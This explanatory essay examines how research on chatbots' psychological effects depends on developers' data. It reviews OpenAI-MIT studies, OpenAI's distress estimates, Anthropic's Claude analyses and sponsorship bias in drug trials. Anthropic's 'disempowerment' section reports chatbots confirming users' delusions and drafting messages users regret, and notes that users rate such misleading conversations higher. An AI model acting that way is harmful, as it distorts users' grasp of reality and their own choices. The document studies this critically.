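# Keeping research on AI's psychological effects credible when it depends on company data

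## Why does this research depend on company data?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general assistants, while Replika and Character.AI offer something closer to companionship. People bring personal troubles to both kinds. The US Government Accountability Office reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. It is still unclear whether such use leaves people better or worse off, and a growing number of researchers are trying to find out by measuring users' loneliness, dependence, distress and wellbeing.

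Every message to a chatbot passes through its developer's computers, so the developer holds the records that would best show how chatbots affect people psychologically. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how to study people and chatbots over time, notes that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-run chat data and that the public has no access to it. Much of the research therefore consists of company-dependent studies, meaning studies that nobody could have done without a developer's data, staff, product changes or money. These companies also have a stake in the findings. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the industry controls the evidence regulators might use to act against it.

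### One question and four ways to study it

A chatbot's memory, which carries facts from one conversation into the next, might plausibly make lonely users more dependent on it, meaning that they need it for comfort in a way that is hard to give up. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce is better company than one that has to be told again, and perhaps harder to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, advises designers not to use memory to create exclusivity or dependency. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice chatbot with memory over ten daily sessions. Students who felt remembered in one session tended to open up more in the next. But the study had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory, and it did not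 measure dependence.

The cheapest way to go further is a survey. Researchers could ask users how lonely and dependent they feel and whether they have memory switched on, then ask again a year later. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, but only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. If the most dependent users were too unwell to reply, or the least dependent had lost interest, the remaining respondents would not represent the original group. The paper applies a statistical correction, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who dropped out. Even with no dropout, a survey wouldn't show whether memory makes users more dependent, because dependent users may be more likely to switch it on.

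Experiments deal with that problem. In a *randomized controlled trial*, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Researchers outside the company can run such trials on a product as sold. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika and others to an activity without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half of them for two weeks and the rest for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

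Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to express an *effect size* on a common scale. On a hypothetical loneliness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.10 is one point. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. It is also uncertain. A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated studies. The figures that Zhao and colleagues report give an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, or a tenth of a point to almost two points on the hypothetical questionnaire. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), which is another reason for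 caution.

The trial also had a *preregistration*, a public, dated statement of hypotheses and planned analyses that researchers make before they know the results. This is meant to stop them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Zhao and colleagues departed from their plan in three ways, including the statistical model behind the main result, and listed each departure. A model closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

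This design can't isolate the effect of memory, though, because it blocks ChatGPT entirely. Outsiders can't remove only the memory themselves, but they could pay participants to switch it off where the settings allow. The participants would then know what they had given up, and the researchers would have to trust them to leave it off. Building a chatbot from scratch gives researchers full control but makes the study less realistic. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEM-STRESS*, a four-week study of 60 adults. Both of their chatbots remembered past conversations, and only one also used body data from a smart ring. They measured stress and did not assign people at random. Someone could run a similar study comparing chatbots with and without conversational memory, but a month with a laboratory chatbot is a poor substitute for two years with a commercial one.

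Sample size is a further obstacle. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. A single feature presumably has a smaller effect than the whole product, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 12,500 people. If the question is about lonely users, all of them would have to be lonely. Measuring each person repeatedly reduces these numbers, but few university laboratories could afford even the smaller samples.

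Developers have many users, and their *usage logs*, the records they keep of users' conversations, settings and time spent, would let them compare users before and after memory was added to their accounts. Since nobody can read millions of conversations, they would use a *classifier*, an automated tool (here usually a language model) that labels conversations, for example as showing emotional dependence. When the thing being labeled is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations show real dependence, and that a classifier catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest. It will produce 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags will be right, and the share of conversations flagged will be about eleven times the true rate. If the company's engineers then cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the apparent rate of dependence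 will drop by more than four-fifths even though no user has changed.

Logs also contain only what people typed, which may not show how they felt. *Long-term Measurements* warns that a user who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. A rise in emotional conversations may be due to a bereavement rather than the product.

The best evidence on how a chatbot's memory feature affects users would come from an experiment on the live product. The developer would turn memory off for some randomly chosen users, leave it on for the others, and follow both groups for months with logs and a short questionnaire. No outsider can do this alone. Even the trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab left memory on for everyone (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Ethics also limits such experiments, because users should know about and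 agree to experiments on their emotional wellbeing, and those who agree may not be typical.

### What only the developer holds

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing the whole user population, which only the developer knows. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm. It gave a close view of those 19 people but could not show how common such cases are. OpenAI was able to estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

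Such estimates rely on safety flags, which a company's automated systems put on conversations that suggest suicidal intent, delusion or unhealthy attachment. Outsiders can see the totals if the company publishes them, but not the flagged conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that its detection has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially, but its announcement gave no error rate, which is a large gap given the arithmetic above.

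Developers also have long-term records of how people use their products. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which suggests that the effects of these products build up over time. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of how long they had held an account. A company could look up when each account was opened and track what the user did over the following years without a second survey.

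Developers change their models often, sometimes without much notice, and only they have a full list of what changed and when. OpenAI estimated that one update in autumn 2025 cut unwanted responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80% compared with the August version of the same model. A trial that ran through that autumn would have tested two different versions under the same name. Outsiders also cannot easily test older versions. When Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how 77 model variants respond to simulated users in crisis, the older models were no longer in the consumer apps. Transluce could reach them only through the interface that software developers use, where they may have behaved differently.

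Internal experiments are the hardest of these records to know about, because a company doesn't have to say that it ran one. OpenAI did report a test of "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. Users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. Readers cannot know how many other tests there were. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the same problem about a paper by Facebook employees on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. The measure might have been the company's first attempt or only the first that worked.

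A company may hold data that it has never studied. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article, OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT. One of the researchers described that work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

### Forms of dependence

Researchers can depend on a developer in four ways, and each gives the company a different kind of influence.

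| What the company supplies | For the memory question | Where the company gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Conversations, memory settings, time spent | It selects which records and which period researchers see |
| Product access | Accounts with memory switched off | It decides which versions of the product they can compare |
| Staff time | Engineers who extract the records and explain them | Its employees may shape the measures and the analysis |
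| Money | Salaries and payments to participants | It chooses which projects and people to support |

A single study can depend on companies in several ways. Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users discuss mental health, and special access to products from both companies and from Google DeepMind. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a mental health chatbot, received funding from the chatbot's developer, Slingshot AI, and three of the authors were current or former Slingshot AI employees.

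These kinds of help come with terms that a researcher has to accept, through three arrangements. A *data access agreement* is a contract that sets out which data a researcher may see, where, for what purpose and under what duties. *Pre-publication review* is a company's right to read a manuscript before it is published, which can range from a right only to comment to a power to block publication. Company *co-authorship* means that employees help design the study, analyse the results and write them up.

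All of them can create a *conflict of interest*, which exists when someone has a financial or personal stake that could sway their professional judgment, whether or not it does. A company's involvement is therefore a reason to examine a study more closely, but it doesn't show that the result is false. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of industry influence, write that each of the benefits Meta's own researchers have found in Facebook "may well be true". Their complaint is that other findings were never published.

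### Three tests of credibility

*Independence* depends on who chose the question, the measures, the comparison group, the records to include and the wording of the conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside experts who assess AI companies from within, calls for full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and no payment that depends on the findings. These conditions are sensible, but it is hard to make them complete. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's detailed standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also has no remedy for an evaluator's hope of being invited back, which may matter most where the company is the only source of data.

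*Completeness* means that all the results are visible, including null findings, abandoned analyses and whole studies that a company shelved. Preregistration helps, but less so when a company is involved, because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe, the company can try out study designs in private and preregister the one it already expects to turn out well.

*Checkability* is whether outsiders can verify the data and the analysis. A study can do well on this and badly on independence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) has two authors who work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, and own Microsoft stock. They disclose this and promise open access to the test cases, the chatbots' raw responses, the clinicians' ratings and the code, which would let a skeptical reader redo the analysis. They can share this material because the messages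 came from a language model, not from patients. The Slingshot-funded pilot studied real people's conversations, and its researchers shared their code but withheld the transcripts, citing the sample size and the sensitivity of the data. Sensitivity is a strong reason to withhold transcripts, and it applies to nearly every study of real users in distress. To check those studies, outsiders need a way to examine the conversations without making them public.

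## What have company-run and joint studies of chatbot users found?

In 2025, Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over millions of ChatGPT conversations, so that people didn't have to read them, and surveyed some of the users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomized trial with 981 people. The same eleven researchers wrote both papers, four from OpenAI and seven from the MIT Media Lab. The two studies' findings differ in places, which shows how misleading a company's logs can be without an experiment.

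### The platform study

The study of ChatGPT users looked mainly at Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk aloud with the chatbot in real time. OpenAI expected speech to lead to emotional use more readily than typing.

To find emotional use, OpenAI wrote a set of 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1. Each is a written question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and self-esteem issues. The other 20 are narrower, and each runs only if a broad classifier linked to it gives a positive answer. Twelve of these concern what the user says (for example, whether the user is seeking emotional support), six what the chatbot says (for example, whether it uses a pet name), and two an exchange between them. This saves a lot of computing, but the narrower classifiers never run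 on a conversation that the broad ones miss.

Some of the classifiers' questions are imprecise. The classifier for affectionate language also counts appreciation, and its examples include "Thank you for being here", so it may count politeness as well as attachment. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and published no error rates. Phang and colleagues say that the results describe general patterns and are not precise about individual conversations. OpenAI also released the prompts, so other researchers can run the same classifiers on their own conversations, though not on OpenAI's.

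The study compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages sent on a given day became a *power user* and stayed in that group until the study ended. The *control users* were a random sample of voice users. OpenAI started following power users only once they were already using ChatGPT heavily, so if someone had become steadily more dependent over the month before, the study would have missed it.

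Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users, and a few classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most classifiers. The emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, where a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. Over the three-month study, most users triggered the classifiers at a steady or declining rate, while a small group triggered them more often. The logs can't show whether ChatGPT caused the increase.

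OpenAI also showed both groups an 11-question survey in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. OpenAI asked, for instance, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset to lose access to it, but none of the questions measured loneliness. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each saw ChatGPT as a friend. But the survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed voice users who used ChatGPT only on their phones. The paper doesn't give a response rate.

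OpenAI could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This is the paper's best evidence that the classifiers detect something real, although a classifier's results can correlate with friendship overall even if it misclassifies many conversations.

A preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations seemed to confirm OpenAI's expectation about voice. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. These logs alone can't establish that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from them.

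### The trial

The trial suggests this conclusion would have been wrong. Participants used specially created ChatGPT accounts for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chat modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three daily tasks, making nine groups of about 109 people. The two voices ran on the same model, but OpenAI's system instructed the engaging one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the neutral one to be "formal, composed, and efficient". For the daily task, participants received a personal conversation prompt (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), a non-personal one (such as learning to budget) or no prompt.

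When people were randomly assigned to text or voice, the classifiers no longer fired more often for voice. ChatGPT's messages triggered them more often in text than in either voice mode, and there was no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations probably choose voice.

The main outcomes came from four questionnaires.

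| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range of scores | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Socializing with other people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of ChatGPT | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The last column matters because any dependence that developed in the first week is already included in the starting score. The dependence questionnaire is also an odd fit because it covers things like intense longing for a partner, and a person could rely heavily on ChatGPT every evening without feeling that.

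The reported results of the randomized comparisons changed. In March 2025, Phang and colleagues summarised the trial as finding that both voice modes were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, after "controlling for usage duration". They also reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues instead report that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

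The later statement is safer to rely on. Random assignment makes the voice and text groups comparable as wholes. Controlling for duration means comparing people who used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time, but the assigned mode may have affected how long they talked. Suppose an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for an hour when text would have kept them for ten minutes. Matching people on time spent would then compare different kinds of people. It would also exclude any harm that an engaging product does by getting people to use it more. Phang and colleagues report that the most common condition among the heaviest-using tenth of participants was the engaging voice with no set task. This pattern is worrying, though they don't test whether it was due to chance.

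The estimates of time spent may also be too low for text users, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers estimated time from the gaps between messages, counting a gap of under a minute in full and anything longer as 15 seconds. Three minutes spent typing a long question is therefore recorded as 15 seconds. A text user may have spent more time than a voice user with the same recorded time, so if heavier use goes with worse outcomes, text will look worse than it is. This could account for some of the apparent benefit of voice.

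Finding no significant effect also doesn't show that design makes no difference. Each comparison between two chat modes involved about 650 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found for giving up AI altogether. People in the voice groups could also switch to text, which would make any difference harder to detect.

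Dropout is a bigger concern. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study by filling in all the main surveys and holding at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. The results leave out those who quit, and people who disliked the voice might have quit more often than people who disliked typing. The groups may therefore have differed by the end, even though they were alike when the researchers assigned them.

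Participants were also slightly less lonely on average at the end of the month and socialized less, but the study cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change because no group went without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues list the lack of such a group among the things they would do differently.

### Heavy use

The trial's most widely cited result is that people who used ChatGPT more did worse. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues say this held regardless of experimental condition. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialized less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

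However, participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so the link with heavy use is a correlation that the experiment's randomization doesn't support. The researchers preregistered two questions, about chat modes and tasks, and neither covered heavy use.

The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socializing was −0.217. Squared, that is about 0.05, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. Causation could run in either direction. People who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use still predicted less socializing in the trial's main analysis, which adjusts for starting scores. This makes it harder to attribute the result to how heavy users differed at the start. But the adjustment doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship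 ended in the second week might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and the statistics would look the same as if ChatGPT use had reduced their socializing.

Dismissing the finding would still be a mistake, because the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues points in the same direction. That trial did randomize people, and it did not depend on OpenAI.

### How large was the study?

Published accounts differ on the size of the platform study. The preprint by Phang and colleagues describes about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. In the copy on OpenAI's website, the abstract gives the total as over 4 million conversations, but the introduction still gives 3 million. OpenAI's public announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions".

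The largest number is probably a count of classifications, though it might be a count of individual messages. Running an average of twelve classifiers on each of 3 million conversations gives 36 million classifications, and twelve is plausible when the program skips many of the 25. The announcement doesn't define "interaction", and a reader who takes it to mean a conversation will think the study was at least ten times larger than it was. For the findings about heavy users, the most important number is about 6,000 people.

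### Who controlled each step

According to the paper's statement of contributions, OpenAI and MIT researchers designed, ran and analysed the trial together. The announcement, however, credits OpenAI with the platform analysis and MIT with running the trial. The table follows the paper and marks anything the paper leaves out as "not stated".

| Step | Platform study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Not stated | OpenAI and MIT, who designed the trial jointly |
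| Sample | OpenAI, from its own users | OpenAI and MIT, through the recruitment service CloudResearch |
| Product settings | Users' own settings on the live product | Joint design; who wrote the voice instructions is not stated |
| Questionnaires | OpenAI, after consulting MIT | OpenAI and MIT, using existing scales |
| Classifiers | OpenAI | OpenAI, using the same set |
| Raw data | OpenAI; whether MIT had any access is not stated | Who held the data is not stated |
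| Analysis | OpenAI | OpenAI and MIT |
| Funding | Not stated | Not stated, including who paid participants $100 each |
| Release | Joint announcement; any right to delay or block publication is not stated | Same |

Phang and colleagues' paper lists the authors' employers on its first page but has no funding statement or declaration of interests. It would be normal and proper for OpenAI to have paid for most of the work, but readers have to guess whether it did, and they can't tell whether MIT could have published a result that OpenAI disliked. The trial is still clearly more independent than the platform study, because university researchers shared in the design and analysis and an outside ethics board approved it. In the platform study, one company chose the users, wrote the classifiers, held the data and analysed the results.

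### Estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment. One person can appear in more than one category, so adding the percentages could count some people more than once.

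OpenAI gave only percentages. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied them to the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed earlier that month, so 0.07% became 560,000 people and 0.15% became 1.2 million. The article described the 560,000 as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI was estimating how many people show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever they had come to ChatGPT for.

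How reliable is the figure of 560,000? Suppose that it is simply the number of users whom OpenAI's system flagged. Some of those flags will be mistakes, and the system will have missed some real cases. Let *F* be the number of flagged users, *N* the total number of users, *a* the false-alarm rate among people with no real signs, and *c* the share of real cases that the system catches. The real number is then

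(*F* − *aN*) / (*c* − *a*).

With 800 million users, even tiny changes in *a* have a large effect.

| False-alarm rate | Share of real cases caught | Real number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | about 960,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | about 600,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | about 320,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | about 200,000 |

All four rows produce the same published figure of 0.07%. A system that was right about 99.93% of healthy users would produce it even if there were no real cases. Some of those 800 million people surely do have psychosis or mania, but the true number could easily be a third of the published figure or nearly twice as large.

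OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for such errors before publishing them, or how many flagged messages a user must have to be counted. If one is enough, people who write a lot are more likely to be counted by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about one in 2,000 of the people who send 50 messages a week.

The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether the user was ill. To find the error rate of the distress estimates, clinicians would have to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The unflagged sample would have to be very large because missed cases are rare. Outsiders could do this work in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system that lets them read sensitive records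 without taking them away.

OpenAI's claims of improvement have a similar weakness. The company reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of "desired behavior" after its autumn update, but it wrote the definition and ran the measurement on its own traffic. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This is better evidence because people with relevant training made the judgments, although OpenAI supplied the cases and recruited the clinicians. Neither measure shows what happened to the users, since a reply that encourages someone to ring a friend can score perfectly and have no effect.

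### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic has published similar research on its own chatbot, Claude. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) used automated tools to sort about 4.5 million conversations, and classed 2.9% as emotional or personal, such as counselling, coaching and companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. In the supportive conversations, Claude rarely resisted users' requests, and users' language tended to become slightly more positive as a conversation went on.

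Anthropic was right to present that last result cautiously, because the study had no survey and didn't follow people over time. Someone who feels better at the end of each conversation may still be growing more dependent from month to month, which is how one would expect such a habit to form.

A second study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment", meaning that a chatbot leads people to see reality less accurately, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A chatbot might, for example, confirm a user's belief that a relative is plotting against them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends word for word and later regrets. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They found severe potential in fewer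 than one in 1,000 conversations, with higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. The rate rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential.

Readers can't use these rates to judge whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT. Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users, so a person who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to appear in Anthropic's count. The companies also looked for different things with different classifiers. At rates below one in 1,000, Anthropic's estimates are open to the same kind of error as OpenAI's.

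### Findings that the companies might not have wanted

These companies have published several results that are unfavorable to them. OpenAI put its name to a finding that the people who use ChatGPT most tend to do worse, which is uncomfortable for any business that benefits from frequent use. It also released a percentage that works out to over a million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic's result about ratings may be the most awkward, because developers use people's preferences to train their models. If users prefer the conversations that mislead them, training on those preferences could make a model worse for them.

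The presentation was more favourable to the companies than the results were. The first finding listed in OpenAI and MIT's announcement is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. That is true as a share of conversations, but ChatGPT has so many users that a small share still involves a great many people. The announcement also states that a more engaging voice "did not lead to more negative outcomes". The trial had too much dropout and too little power to detect small effects to support so firm a claim. The MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* carries the same wording because the two organisations wrote the text together, so it is not an independent account of the findings.

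The timing of a disclosure also matters. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its previous GPT-5 model had met its standard in only 27% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, and reported in the same sentence that the new model scored 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations to be hard, so the 27% is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is still a poor score for a model that millions of people had been talking to. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have published the 27% before it had the 92% to report alongside it.

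## What does drug research show about sponsors and results?

Outsiders can't compare what OpenAI has published about its users with everything it has measured. Researchers have made that comparison for drugs, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, holds the results of many trials that were never published in a journal. Medicine also has thousands of trials with different funders, so researchers can estimate a *sponsorship effect*, the tendency of company-funded studies to report results or conclusions more favourable to the company's product.

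### How large is the sponsorship effect?

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

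The review reports its findings as *risk ratios*, which here means the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
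| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The evidence on harms, which matters most for chatbots, is of very low quality, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

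Reviewers usually judge trials with a standard checklist. It covers whether the researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, and kept patients and staff from knowing who was getting which treatment (*blinding*). It also covers how many patients dropped out and whether the researchers left planned outcomes out of their report. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these points, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, so the checklist can't explain the gap. A trial can pass every item and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Omitted outcomes are also hard to spot, because the published article may not mention them at all.

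The review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its comparison cannot establish cause, because companies might simply fund trials of better drugs. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by comparing trials within the same *meta-analysis*, a statistical pooling of trials on a similar question. They covered 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. On their measure, a figure below 1 means that company-funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The overall figure was 0.95, but the interval of 0.85 to 1.06 includes 1, so they found no clear effect.

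They had planned to split this result in two. Studies that looked only at who paid gave a figure of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. This suggests that a company's control over a study matters more than its money, though the finding comes from eight studies and the researchers call for confirmation. However, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues covering 4,936 trials, reported a preliminary figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding itself. That figure came from about a fifth of their data and was not their main analysis.

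Comparing trials within a meta-analysis also hides some of the bias. If a company tests its drug against a treatment that is easy to beat, this method compares the trial with others that used the same treatment. The 2023 result therefore contradicts Cochrane's less than it first appears to.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, made a tighter comparison, using trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved.

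The drugs' doses, the length of the trials and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained very little of this effect. Unpublished trials explained much more. Adding the 77 that Oostrom could find reduced the effect by about 20%. Registry records suggest that researchers ran roughly four trials for every one with results in the data. If so, unpublished results would account for about 90% of the effect, assuming the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones Oostrom found. If they don't, the true share could be quite different.

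The evidence on antipsychotics is mixed. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* cites a review in which nine out of ten head-to-head studies favoured the funder's drug. But *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* found no average advantage for sponsors' drugs in blinded trials (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.04). Oostrom's result for antipsychotics alone was also not statistically significant. Part of the disagreement may come from counting wins, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

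### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

A company or its researchers make many choices in a study, and a few of those choices can tilt the result without anyone inventing data. The table gives examples from drug trials, with rough equivalents in chatbot research.

| Choice | Drug trial | Chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A placebo (dummy treatment), although a good treatment exists | The company's new model against its own older one |
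| Dose | Too little of the rival drug | A few minutes' use a day, when the worry is about people who talk for hours |
| Outcome | The most flattering of several symptom scales | The quality of the chatbot's replies, without the users' health |
| Duration | Eight weeks for a drug that people take for years | Four weeks for a habit that may take a year to form |
| Reporting | Unsuccessful trials stay unpublished | Only successful product tests appear |
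| Interpretation | Emphasis on a secondary benefit after the main result fails | "No harm" after a study too small to detect it |

Most of these choices can also have a good reason, so readers can't infer a motive from the design. Short trials are cheaper, and a new drug needs a comparison with placebo if nobody knows whether it works at all.

St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, shows how difficult the judgment can be. As Oostrom recounts, an independent meta-analysis in 1996 found that it worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Its investigators criticised earlier studies for using inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer's trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the remedy's advocates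 did not expect it to help. Both findings could be correct, because they concern different patients.

Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports that 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of other trials. The gap was smaller when trials were grouped by type of comparison. It was 85% to 71% among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and 89% to 80% among those with a placebo or no comparison treatment. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 of the trials lacked industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

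Companies can also shape the evidence before and after a trial. They may support researchers whose honest methods already tend to produce favourable results, and they decide which findings to follow up. The National Academies' workshop report *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) includes an example from the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez. He described a very large drug trial whose sponsor had little or no interest in paying for further analyses after the results came out roughly neutral.

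### The missing antidepressant trials

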